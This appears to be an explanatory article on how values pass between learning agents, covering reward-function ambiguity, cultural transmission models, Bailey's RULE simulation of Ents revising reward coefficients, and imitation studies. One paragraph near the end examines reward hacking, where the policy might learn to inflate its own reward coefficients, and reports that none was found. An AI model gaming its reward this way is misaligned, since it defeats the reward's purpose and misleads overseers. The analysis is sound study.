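# How the Passing On of Values Changes What a Population of Learning Agents Pursues

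## Rewards, values and the ways they are passed on

A learning agent is anything that changes its behavior based on experience, such as a rat in a maze, a child, or a program that plays Go. Many such agents also learn from one another. They may pass on skills, beliefs, or values, where a value is a lasting disposition to treat some outcome as worth pursuing. If values change a little as they pass from agent to agent, a population can come to pursue something that its first members did not. Since the 1970s, biologists and anthropologists have built mathematical models of how learned traits spread and change among humans, in a field called cultural evolution. Computer scientists now study the same process in simulated learners and in groups of agents built on language models.

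### Reward function, policy and behaviour

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, describes a cycle in which an agent acts, observes a reward or a punishment, and adjusts its later actions to suit. Take a forager who spends each morning either at some berry bushes or on a road where travellers drop coins. A morning at the bushes yields three mouthfuls of food, and a morning on the road yields five coins. The forager's reward function, the rule that scores its experiences, might be:

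reward = (food coefficient × mouthfuls) + (coin coefficient × coins)

With a food coefficient of 1 and a coin coefficient of 0.2, the bushes score 3 and the road scores 1. The forager has to learn this from experience. The simplest learning rule Jansson gives comes from the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner. After each experience, the expectation *V* changes by α(λ − *V*), where λ is what the experience was worth and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5 and the forager starts out expecting nothing, its first morning at the bushes raises *V* to 1.5, its second raises it to 2.25, and later ones bring it close to 3.

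The softmax, a common formula for turning expectations into choices, makes the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to the power β*V*. At β = 0 the forager chooses at random, and at high β it almost always takes the option with the higher expectation. At β = 1, once it has learned what both places offer, it goes to the bushes on about 88% of mornings. If the coin coefficient rises from 0.2 to 1, the road scores 5 and the bushes 3, so the forager goes to the road on about 88% of mornings instead.

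The forager's policy is its learned mapping from what it observes to what it does, in this case the 88–12 split. Its behaviour is what it goes on to do on particular mornings, which depends on the world as well as on the policy. Its values, in the sense that matters for cultural transmission, are the two coefficients. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use "value" for something else, the total reward that an agent expects from a situation.)

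### Alike in behaviour, unlike in values

Suppose a second forager has a coin coefficient of 5, twenty-five times the first one's, and both live in a valley that no traveller visits. Their coin coefficients are always multiplied by zero, so the two foragers behave identically, and no one could tell them apart by watching them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this problem extends by cataloguing the changes to a reward function that leave an agent's behaviour unchanged. One is changing the reward for events that cannot happen in the agent's environment, as in the coinless valley. Another is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, at least for an agent that always takes the best action. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described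 in 1999. This assigns a number Φ(*s*) to every place *s* and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the agent's discount factor for future rewards. The forager might gain a small bonus for each step towards the bushes and lose a little reward for each step away. Over a whole journey the bonuses and penalties cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the best route does not change.

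Skalse and colleagues derived their results for an observer with unlimited demonstrations, so more data does not help. Agents that choose by softmax do reveal slightly more about their rewards than agents that always choose the best option. Doubling both of the forager's coefficients, for example, would take it to the bushes on 98% of mornings instead of 88%. But an observer who does not know β could instead conclude that the coefficients were the same and the forager was choosing more strictly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general limit that an observer cannot use a softmax policy to distinguish two reward functions that both produce it.

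Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless wherever all the candidate reward functions lead to the same outcome. A young forager who copies what its elders do each morning loses nothing as long as the valley has no coins. Once a road brings coins within reach, the two elders behave differently, and the youngster, who picked up only the habit of going to the bushes, has inherited neither elder's attitude to coins.

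Agents with the same values can also behave differently. Suppose two foragers share the coefficients 1 and 0.2, but one lives where the bushes yield only half a mouthful. For that forager the road scores 1 and the bushes 0.5, so it spends 62% of its mornings picking up coins. It does this because berries are scarce, though a neighbour might think it is greedy for coins. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, makes the same point about standard reinforcement learning: an agent with a fixed reward function adapts to new conditions by finding new ways to meet the same objective. An agent can therefore copy another's behaviour without adopting the value behind it, or adopt the value and still behave quite differently.

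### Routes of transmission

Cultural transmission is the passing of acquired behaviour, beliefs or values between agents by any route other than genes. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, counted as culture anything an individual learns by imprinting, conditioning, observation, imitation or direct teaching. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) includes values and desires among the traits whose development depends on social learning.

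The usual names for the routes by which values are passed on come from epidemiology, as the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission* notes. Vertical transmission is from parents to their children, oblique transmission is from other members of the older generation, such as teachers, to the younger one, and horizontal transmission is between members of the same generation. In species like ours, genes are transmitted only vertically.

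A recent survey suggests that the routes by which values are passed on differ from trait to trait. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, questioned 1,905 students at an Australian university and about 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. In the 582 networks that included at least one parent and one friend, they estimated how closely students matched each group while holding the other constant. For religiosity, the standardised coefficient was 0.52 for parents and 0.27 for friends. For political orientation, the two were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30, and for screen use the coefficient was higher for friends, at 0.22 against 0.15. These figures measure resemblance, which can come from transmission but also from the genes parents pass on and from students picking friends who are already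 like them.

The mathematical study of these routes began with two papers by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in 1973. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), the two geneticists wanted to answer public claims that genes determine intelligence, so they produced the first model of how a trait behaves when people can also get it from someone other than their parents. One result was that the amount of variation in a population depends on the balance between vertical and oblique transmission. Their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, applied the biological concepts of mutation, selection and random drift to learned traits.

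Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, added the psychology of the learner. Fogarty and colleagues single out two ideas from their early work, which reached a wide readership through the book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Transmission bias is a systematic tendency to copy some individuals or some content more than others. The best-known example is conformity, in which learners disproportionately copy whatever is common. Guided variation occurs when individuals change what they acquired from others through their own learning, then pass on the changed version. *Culture without copying or selection* explains that Richerson and Boyd mean learning that tends to raise fitness, unlike random copying error, though some other writers play down this direction.

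### Selection, and inheritance of what a parent has learned

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin noted that the conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural instead of genetic. They also don't require scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still comes to make up most of the population.

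Selection can't change the foragers' average coin coefficient unless all the conditions hold. If every forager has the same coefficient, there are no differences to select between. If coefficients differ but children acquire theirs at random, the success of one generation doesn't affect the coefficients of the next. If children take after their parents but the coefficient doesn't affect how many children a forager raises, only chance or altered copying can change the average.

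"Propagation" is a better word than "reproduction" here because a value can spread without its bearers having children. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) uses that term for a mechanism like natural selection that works as learned items pass from demonstrators to observers. Cultural success is harder to count than reproductive success. Jansson warns that cultural fitness has no clear definition, and suggests that for reinforcement learners it may have more to do with how long an agent keeps a trait than with how often others copy it.

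Culture also lets a parent pass on what it has learned, which the textbook picture of genetic evolution leaves out. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who held in the early nineteenth century that animals pass on changes they acquire through use and disuse. The term is usually contrasted with "Darwinian" inheritance, which is slightly misleading historically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, Darwin also believed that offspring could inherit learned habits. To explain how, he proposed that particles called gemmules travelled from all parts of the body to the sex cells.

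A programmer can let a learning agent copy its revised coefficients into its offspring. In Bailey's simulation, mothers adjust the weights on coin-collecting and other activities in the light of their own lives, then pass the adjusted weights on. The effect on a population can be large even without selection. Suppose every forager leaves the same number of children, raises its coin coefficient by 0.1 during its life, and passes on the new figure. After four generations the coefficient has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, and five coins score as much as three mouthfuls of food. Selection can also act on the revised coefficients, so the two processes often run together.

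### Two meanings of drift

Random drift is change in how common a trait is, caused by chance in who gets copied. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modelled it by drawing each new individual's cultural parents at random, just as population geneticists draw genetic ones. If half of a population of twenty holds some value and each member of the next generation copies one randomly chosen elder, the share holding that value typically changes by about eleven percentage points in one generation, compared with about one point in a population of two thousand.

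Jansson gives an everyday example in which guests arrive one at a time and choose among five restaurants. The probability of choosing a restaurant is proportional to the number of people already there plus one, so an empty restaurant can still be chosen. At every step, each seated guest has a 2% chance of leaving. Although the restaurants are equally good, they soon differ considerably in popularity, and the most popular one changes during the evening.

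Value drift is a lasting departure of an agent's or a population's values from a stated starting point, whatever the cause. Random drift, selection, biased copying and the Lamarckian revision of coefficients can all produce it. The fall in Italian family size is a plausible human case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Italian women in the nineteenth century went from having about five children on average to about two. Natural selection is a poor explanation, since these women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that women acquired the preference for a small family from their peers and from their mothers' generation. With vertical transmission alone, the preference would have become rarer, because women who held it had fewer children to teach. Their model also required women to be disposed to adopt the preference while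 it was still rare around them, a condition that is hard to guess without the mathematics. If women had copied the local majority, large families would have persisted.

This case is uncertain in the same way as that of the foragers on the road. A birth rate is a measure of behaviour, and it could also have fallen because children became more expensive, even if no one's preferences changed.

### From one agent's experience to the next generation's

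Value change in a population runs in a loop. Jansson describes its general form using a diagram that sociologists call Coleman's boat, after James Coleman. Conditions in the population shape what individuals encounter, individuals change and influence one another, and their altered behaviour adds up to new conditions. For the foragers, the loop might start with a year in which travellers drop far more coins than usual. Some foragers adjust their values in response by raising the coin coefficient, and they pass this change on to their children or neighbours. Once enough of them spend their mornings on the road, collective behaviour shifts and the bushes grow wild. The next learners then grow up with few berries in reach and many coin-gatherers around them.

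The loop can break at several points. In the year of plenty, a forager may go to the road more often only because there are more coins there, while its coefficient stays at 0.2. It will go back to the bushes once the coins run out. Or the children may copy the walk to the road without picking up the taste for coins.

The step from individuals to the collective needs particular care because, as Jansson stresses, collective outcomes are often more than the sum of individual changes. In a variant of the restaurant model, some diners avoid any place less than 10% full, others any place less than 20% full, and so on. A single extra guest can then take a restaurant from 9% full to having no free table. If foragers likewise use the road only when enough others are there for safety, a very small rise in a few coin coefficients could empty the bushes within days. A much larger rise, spread among foragers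 who all wait for company, might have no visible effect.

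## Parents that pass on revised rewards to their offspring

The mothers in Bailey's simulation revise their reward coefficients before passing them on. In older simulations, children inherited rewards with only random changes, and selection favoured some changes over others.

### History: rewards shaped by selection

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each simulated creature two neural networks, one to score its situation and one to choose its actions. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), evolution set the starting weights of both networks, but learning changed only the one that chose actions. A creature born with a preference for something harmful therefore kept that preference all its life.

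Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* which reward function would serve an agent best. Given a measure of fitness *F*, the optimal reward function is

*R\** = the *R* that maximises the expected value of *F*(*h*)

where *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *R*. Abrantes and colleagues add that in a population of learners *R\** keeps moving, because each agent's behaviour alters the conditions that the others face.

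In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) used no explicit fitness measure. Agents bred and died according to their energy, and children inherited randomly mutated reward weights on eating and on effort. A positive weight on food evolved from random starting values. The weight on effort became either slightly negative or strongly positive. The positive result is odd, since an agent that enjoys effort wastes energy. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), the same two researchers added predators. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which amounts to fear. In two of the five standard runs, they instead evolved a positive reward for seeing one, along with a strong liking for the company of other prey.

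*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether selection could produce unselfish rewards. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some of the five players leave the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns them nothing. Each agent had an evolving reward network that could make other players' gains rewarding. When each agent had its own network and met random partners, the networks evolved to reward selfish behavior, and the agents did no better than agents without such networks. When all five players in a game used the same network, and networks spread according to the group's total return, the agents cooperated.

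In none of these simulations does an agent's experience alter the rewards it hands down.

### How RULE works

Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), does let experience in. Its setting is a small simulated world where plants grow and animals called Ents eat them, breed and die. An Ent lives for up to 200 seconds of simulated time and chooses what to do every 0.02 seconds. Its reward at each step is

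reward = (θ_eat × food eaten) + (θ_birth × offspring) + (θ_pain × pain) + (θ₁ × ΔC₁) + (θ₂ × ΔC₂) + (θ₃ × ΔC₃) + (θ₄ × ΔC₄)

Each θ is a reward coefficient. The four ΔC terms are changes in the Ent's holdings of four "currencies": a processed food, a service comparable to grooming, a skill comparable to playing music, and coins. Bailey started the coefficients at 0.3 for eating (a table in the appendix has 0.25), 1 for offspring, 0.1 for each of the first three currencies, and 0.3 for coins.

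The pain coefficient, which covers being bitten, hard collisions and dying early, stays at −1 throughout. The other six coefficients are measured against it.

Along with the coefficients, each Ent inherits a set of expectations. For every component except pain, these are the total reward an Ent should have earned by a given age, with ages grouped into 20-second bins. An Ent that gives birth at 60 seconds has had less time to find coins than one that gives birth at 160, so using a single figure for all ages would put Ents that give birth early at a disadvantage. Bailey obtained the starting expectations by running the world for 10,000 seconds with the policy and coefficients frozen, until the figures settled.

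The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. From birth, the Ent keeps a running total of the reward it has earned from each component.
2. When it gives birth, it compares each total with the inherited expectation for its age.
3. If the total is higher, the coefficient goes up by a fixed step β and the expectation by a fixed step α. If the total is lower, both go down by the same steps.
4. The newborn receives the revised coefficients and expectations.

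The revision depends only on the direction of the difference, so a mother who beat the expectation by one coin makes the same change as one who beat it by twenty. The father contributes genes for traits such as body size and lifespan, but nothing to the coefficients. In Bailey's pseudocode, the revision also overwrites the mother's own coefficients, so her second child starts from coefficients that she has revised twice.

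For coins, the appendix lists β = 0.0114 and α = 0.00113. Suppose the expectation for a mother's age bin is 0.6, or two coins' worth (an invented figure), and each of her descendants gives birth at about the same age.

| Generation | Inherited coefficient | Expected reward | Coins collected | Reward earned | Coefficient passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.3000 | 0.6000 | 3 | 0.9000 | 0.3114 |
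| Daughter | 0.3114 | 0.6011 | 1 | 0.3114 | 0.3000 |
| Granddaughter | 0.3000 | 0.6000 | 1 | 0.3000 | 0.2886 |

The next descendant inherits a coefficient of 0.2886 and an expectation of 0.5989. If she collects two coins, she earns only 0.5772, so she falls short and lowers the coefficient again, although two coins would have exactly met the expectation when the family started. Because RULE compares rewards rather than coins, a change in the coefficient makes another change in the same direction more likely. Small steps limit this feedback. Bailey found that when β was too large, coefficients always ran to their minimum or maximum.

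### One policy for the whole population

Each Ent has its own coefficients, but all living Ents share a single neural network as their policy, and their combined experience trains it. With a hundred Ents alive, they generate enough experience for an update about every 64 seconds, so a newborn's coefficients can begin to affect the policy within its lifetime.

An Ent cannot act on its own reward coefficients because its network does not observe them. The appendix lists 22 readings that the network does observe, including speed, hunger, the number of coins carried, readiness to breed and the number of neighbours, plus 17 rays that detect nearby objects. Two Ents in the same situation therefore have the same chance of going for a coin, even if one inherited a coefficient of 0.5 and the other 0.1. The network acts as if the coin were worth about 0.3 to both, the average of their coefficients.

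Bailey describes the result as effectively a majority vote on rewards. This description fits the births, since each one moves a coefficient one step up or down. Training the policy is closer to averaging, in which an extreme coefficient counts for more than a moderate one. The average is also weighted, because an Ent that lives long among the coins supplies more experience of coins than one that dies young elsewhere.

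This differs from the simulations by Kanagawa and Doya, in which each agent has its own network and learns from scratch. In those simulations, an agent born with a stronger liking for food tends to learn to eat more, and selection can favour or remove it because of this. An Ent born with a stronger liking for coins behaves like every other Ent, although its liking shifts everyone's behaviour very slightly.

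### The coins challenge

Coins do not benefit an Ent, and Bailey describes collecting them as intentionally frivolous because it uses time and energy that could go into eating and breeding. Under standard conditions, ten coins fall every 10 seconds, and the Ents compete for them. Bailey first measured how many coins a population could survive if it neither learned nor revised its rewards. Up to 30 coins per drop made no difference to survival, but every population died out at 50 or more.

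In the main experiment, the supply rose steadily from 10 coins per drop. It reached 107 after 10,000 seconds under the slow rise and 150 under the fast rise. Runs lasted at most 20,000 seconds, and Bailey never restarted a population that had died out. The table gives the number of populations that survived and, where none survived, the average time to collapse.

| Condition | Fast rise | Slow rise |
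|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Fixed policy, fixed rewards, genetic evolution | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Learning, fixed rewards, genetic evolution | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Learning, RULE | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Learning, RULE, genetic evolution | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) | 9 of 12 |

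None of the 80 populations with fixed rewards survived. With RULE and no genetic evolution, 83% survived the fast rise and 80% survived the slow one. In the survivors, the average coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.04 under the fast rise and 0.03 under the slow one, a drop that takes 23 or 24 more downward steps than upward ones. The coefficients for eating and offspring ended at 0.32 and 0.97. Bailey warns against inferring a population's hidden goal from such figures, but the Ents' behaviour clearly changed. They at first collected more coins as more fell, then left many on the ground. They still picked up coins close by, but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

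The reason learning alone failed is less obvious. Even with coins worth 0.3, an Ent would earn more reward over a full life by collecting fewer, because it would eat more, breed more and avoid the penalty for early death. Bailey suggests that the populations collapsed before they discovered this, and that they might have discovered it with many fresh starts. The training settings may also have contributed. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, with 50 steps per second, so a penalty 10 seconds away counts for less than 1% of its full size. The prospect of starving later therefore does little to discourage an Ent from chasing coins, whereas cutting the coin coefficient changes its immediate reward. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about their evolved motives, which turn the long-run fitness of a group into a reward that an individual can learn from at once.

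### When bodies evolve as well

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with a simple view that RULE rescues populations. Genetic evolution here means that offspring inherit bodily traits, such as maximum size and lifespan, with mutations; it does not change the reward coefficients. Under the fast rise, adding genetic evolution reduced the number of survivals from 10 out of 12 to none. Populations with fixed rewards also collapsed sooner on average when their bodies evolved, in all four comparisons.

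Bailey suggests that an unlucky combination of genes can seriously harm an Ent when coins are already taking up its time, while a lucky combination helps only a little. In the populations that collapsed, average gene values had not yet changed much, but their relative spread had grown by about 25%. Once a population started to shrink, there were more coins for each remaining Ent, which sped up the decline.

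When the rise was slow, the Ents had time to evolve. In the example that Bailey describes, maximum body mass fell from 25 to 13.6 kg, maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds, and Ents began breeding at a much smaller size. From about 14,000 seconds the population grew dramatically, and in the end it collected coins about as fast as they fell. Yet the average coin coefficient in the surviving populations was 0.03, the same as without evolution. There were now so many Ents that casual collecting was enough to clear the ground. An observer counting coins would wrongly conclude that the Ents had gone back to their founders' values.

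### Vitamins, poisons and dormant rewards

Bailey next gave the coins direct effects. A strong "vitamin" added 10 units of stored energy, ten times what a newborn starts with, and multiplied the chance of becoming ready to breed by 5. A weak one added 0.5 units and multiplied the chance by 1.25. In all 12 runs with vitamins, the population survived and the coefficient rose from 0.3 to its upper limit of 1, taking about 4,000 seconds with strong vitamins and 8,000 with weak ones. The eating coefficient fell to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, as the Ents came to live largely on vitamins. This works while vitamins are available, but Bailey did not test what happens if the supply stops.

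A weak "poison" took half a unit of energy and halved the chance of breeding, while a strong one took 2 units and cut the chance by nine-tenths. Nine of 12 populations survived weak poison, with a final coefficient of about 0.01, and none of 12 survived strong poison. Bailey attributes the difference to whether a population can adapt before the poison wipes it out, and argues that it cannot when the poison increases quickly. But in these results the weak poison increased slowly and the strong poison quickly, so it is unclear whether speed or strength was decisive.

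The poison coefficient stopped near zero, although it was allowed to fall to −1. The way RULE works may explain this. If the coefficient were negative, each poison would reduce a mother's reward, and the mothers who had picked up the fewest would have earned more than the others. Their totals would tend to exceed the expectation, and RULE would raise the coefficient back towards zero. It seems that RULE can remove a liking but has trouble building an aversion like the one that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's prey.

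In the last experiment, Bailey trained a new population in a world without coins and set the coin coefficient to 0.001, leaving the reward dormant. When coins then appeared, the coefficient stayed near zero for the full 20,000 seconds. When vitamins appeared instead, it began to climb after about 2,000 seconds and reached its limit at about 15,000. A few Ents must have picked up the first vitamins by accident, since almost nothing in their rewards encouraged it. Bailey describes one run with coins and one with vitamins, so the experiment demonstrates the effect without measuring how reliable it is.

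### Why a harmful value declines

RULE does not refer to survival, unlike designs that write survival into the reward. Abrantes and colleagues built a reward aligned with the survival and copying of an agent's genes, and *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for every related genotype alive, in proportion to the genes they share. Under RULE, an Ent that gives birth checks only whether it earned more or less than expected. As more and more coins fall, most Ents should find more than their ancestors did, so one might expect the coefficient to rise.

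Bailey's answer is that the Ents who collect the most coins leave fewer offspring. Only mothers revise coefficients, so an Ent that collects many coins but starves before giving birth has no effect on the next generation's values. Suppose half the population collects more coins than expected and half collects fewer, and that the heavy collectors produce 40 of the next 100 births. Forty newborns then inherit a coefficient one step higher than their mother's and sixty inherit one a step lower, so the average coefficient falls by 0.0023. At that rate, the average would take about 114 generations to fall from 0.3 to 0.04, if nothing else changed. A full run lasts a hundred maximum lifespans, and Ents breed well before they die, so a modest difference in births would be enough to cause that fall.

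On this account, the mother's experience matters rather than the coefficient she was born with. Her own coefficient cannot have made her collect more coins than her neighbours, because they all share a policy. Bailey reports lineages in which mothers and daughters both collect many coins while their coefficient climbs, and which then die out. These families most likely collect many coins because of their location. Newborns appear beside their mothers, so a family can stay for generations near the place where coins fall. Selection can then remove high coefficients along with the families that carry them, even though the coefficients did not cause those families to die out. The Price equation, which separates selection from altered copying, could measure how much each contributed.

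The experiments with vitamins best support this explanation. Coins and vitamins went through the same algorithm from the same starting coefficient and under the same fast rise, yet the coefficient for coins fell to 0.04 and the one for vitamins rose to 1. The difference must come from how the objects affected energy and breeding.

The timing is harder to explain. Bailey notes that the coin coefficient was falling from the start of the challenge. Supply was then still below 30 coins per drop, a level that had made no difference to survival in the earlier test, and it did not pass 30 until about 1,400 seconds into the fast rise or 2,100 into the slow one. Collecting coins may already have cost individual Ents some offspring without endangering the population, or the algorithm's own feedback may have started the fall, with harm taking over later. Bailey did not run a neutral condition, with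 the same revisions but with mothers picked at random, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### How far the result reaches

Bailey chose the seven reward components by hand and found workable starting values by trial and error. RULE can change a component's weight but cannot create new components. For example, an Ent could not come to value shade, because no term in its reward function refers to shade. Bailey considers adding dormant components in advance, as in the last experiment, or creating a component whenever something surprising occurs, but has not built a mechanism for the latter.

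Ten survivals in only 12 runs are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%, so the gap between 83% and 80% could easily be due to chance. The gap between RULE and fixed rewards is far too large to be chance, but fixed rewards are an easy comparison because their coefficients could not change at all. No condition let the coefficients mutate at random, so the experiments do not show that revising them through experience works better than random mutation. Bailey also calls for a comparison with agents that have fixed rewards for seeking novelty.

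Another worry is reward hacking, in which a learner earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Here the policy might learn behaviour that pushes up the reward coefficients, so that later Ents earn more for the same actions. Bailey looked for this in populations with RULE and genetic evolution under a constant supply of coins, and found no systematic rise in the coefficients. Bailey suggests that the need to survive keeps rewards in check, because time spent on one activity is lost to another. The policy is also unlikely to learn such behaviour because it cannot observe the coefficients and its horizon of a few seconds is much shorter than a generation. Bailey leaves open whether a more complex world would offer more opportunities for reward hacking. The small, numerous Ents that ended up collecting nearly all the coins are described as a case of "reward co-operation" between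 evolution and learning.

Bailey suggests that agents without offspring could each periodically replace themselves with a revised version. *EvoRS* (2026) describes something similar for a single policy in training. After every *N* policy updates, the method reviews how the reward system has been scoring the policy's responses. If it finds a fault, it proposes alternatives and compares them by replay. This design has no population, so differences in breeding success cannot decide which revisions last.

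RULE also transmits coefficients by only one route. An Ent cannot take a coefficient from its father or from a successful neighbour, so a lineage with a low coefficient for coins can spread it only by producing more young. Learned behaviour spreads much faster because all Ents share a policy, and what one Ent learns reaches the rest at the next update.

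## Learning what to value from other agents

Learners can also take on values during their lives, from playmates, caregivers and strangers, and language models can do so from text that another model wrote.

Copied behaviour is easy to mistake for a copied value. One test is to move the learner somewhere new, away from the agents it learned from. Suppose a forager grew up among agents that gathered coins along roads, and then moves alone to a valley where coins lie in streams. If it starts wading for them, it has learned to value coins, but if it looks for a road to walk along, it has only picked up the habit of walking along roads.

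In research on cultural accumulation in reinforcement learning, each generation of agents learns skills from the last and so collects more reward, but the reward function stays the same. This section covers whether learning from other agents can also change what a learner values.

### Imitation that works like a reward

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) studied what changes in a person who copies someone else. Volunteers chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. In the first experiment, one symbol won a point 70% of the time and lost a point 30% of the time, and the other had the reverse odds. Between their own turns, the volunteers watched another player choose between the same symbols, without seeing whether that player won. They thought the player was a fellow volunteer, but a computer generated the choices. A "skilled"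 demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an "unskilled" one 20% of the time.

The researchers compared three accounts of imitation. Under decision biasing, a demonstration nudges the learner's next choice and has no effect after that. Under model-based imitation, the learner works out what the demonstrator prefers and keeps this in mind separately from its own experience. Under value shaping, the demonstration changes the learner's own estimate of the symbol:

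*Q*(*d*) ← *Q*(*d*) + α × [1 − *Q*(*d*)]

Here *d* is the symbol the demonstrator chose, *Q*(*d*) is the reward the learner expects from it, and α is a learning rate for imitation. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the outcome set to 1, as if the learner had chosen the symbol and won a point. Repeated demonstrations therefore keep raising *Q*(*d*) toward 1, although the learner has won nothing.

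When the demonstrator was skilled, value shaping best explained the choices of an estimated 90% of the 24 people in the first experiment, and of nearly everyone in that condition of the second, which had 44 participants in all. When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model without imitation fitted best. Decision biasing also predicts that a demonstration should affect the learner's next choice more than the one after, but people's choices did not show this drop. Value shaping was again the best model overall in data from 302 people in a different experiment, though it was the best account for only about half of them.

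Najar and colleagues suggest that people who learn this way "adopt their preferences as their own", but the experiments can't support that claim. In value shaping, "value" has its standard meaning of expected reward. The volunteers wanted points throughout, and the demonstrations changed only which symbol seemed likely to provide them. Najar and colleagues also note that a single-step task can't distinguish between an added reward for the copied action, a higher expectation of reward from it, and a stronger tendency to choose it. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, suggest one way to tell reward from imitation. If agreeing with others is rewarding in itself, the reward should also become associated with incidental features of the situation, which wouldn't happen with imitation alone.

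Tasks with many steps can also separate the possibilities. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated agents searching a 10-by-10 grid with walls and four special squares, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. For ten episodes, a learner could watch an expert that had already practised for 120, and then the learner had ten episodes alone. Value-shaping learners added a bonus to the value they expected from any move they saw the expert make. Decision-biasing learners favoured whichever move brought them closer to the expert. Neither kind tried to infer what the expert wanted or knew. Some learners of each kind also built an internal map of the grid and used it to rehearse moves.

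The value-shaping learners reached the expert's level and stayed there after the expert was gone, whether or not they had a map. Decision-biasing learners without a map collapsed and did worse than agents that had never seen an expert. Those with a map kept improving and eventually overtook the value-shaping learners. In every group except the one that collapsed, the learners' expectations, and their maps if they had them, came to resemble the expert's more closely than those of solitary learners did. Simple copying had led the learners into experiences from which they could build similar knowledge themselves.

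In a second experiment, two of the special squares swapped rewards when the expert left. The value-shaping learners' scores dropped at first because the bonuses now favoured the wrong moves, but those with a map recovered. The learners pursued points throughout, whereas a learner that had come to value the expert's favourite square for its own sake would have kept going there. They had learned from the expert where to find points, and nothing in the simulation could have changed their reward functions.

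### Means and ends

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, base their account of human values on the distinction between ends and means. An agent's reward function lists its ends, the outcomes it wants for their own sake. Its transition function holds its beliefs about means, or which actions lead to which outcomes. Rigoli and Lennon ask how culture can turn something neutral into an end, and they find two mechanisms in earlier psychological research.

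In conditioned reinforcement, a neutral thing becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something already desirable. In one experiment, researchers showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar solution. They then paired the sugar with a chemical that made the rats ill, so the rats stopped wanting it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue alone, so they could not have been using the cue as a means to get sugar. People can also learn this way by observation. In another experiment, children who had only watched others receive a cue followed by a reward later worked to obtain the cue.

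In the other mechanism, which Rigoli and Lennon call imitative incentive learning, an agent infers what another agent wants and starts wanting it too. Their main example is a study of children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. After they saw other children receive discs while working on a task, the discs did improve their performance on a different task.

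This comes close to passing the test. The children could see their peers getting discs but not what their peers did to get them, so there was no behaviour to copy. The effect also carried over to another task. It is still unclear whether the discs had become an end in themselves, because the children may have concluded that discs must be good for something, such as swapping for a toy. An experiment like the one with the rats could settle this by making the discs worthless for any other purpose and checking whether children still worked for them.

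Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt about someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. The copier may have come to like the haircut, or may only want the admiration it brings. They say that no one knows how often such copying creates new ends. *On the origin of the reward function* raises a similar question about an experiment by Albert Bandura, in which children who had watched someone attack a doll were later more aggressive towards it, although they had seen no reward for the attack. On one theory, people copy movements automatically, which would not require a new value.

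Rigoli and Lennon propose that the two mechanisms have opposite effects on whole populations. When a society's circumstances change, people experience new pairings of neutral things with rewards and punishments, and some acquire new values. Imitation makes the others slower to change, because most people around them still have the old values. They give the example of the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's people. According to some historians, the surviving peasants found that landlords needed them more, and they came to value freedom and autonomy. Imitation could also explain why a taboo sometimes persists long after the rewards or punishments behind it have gone.

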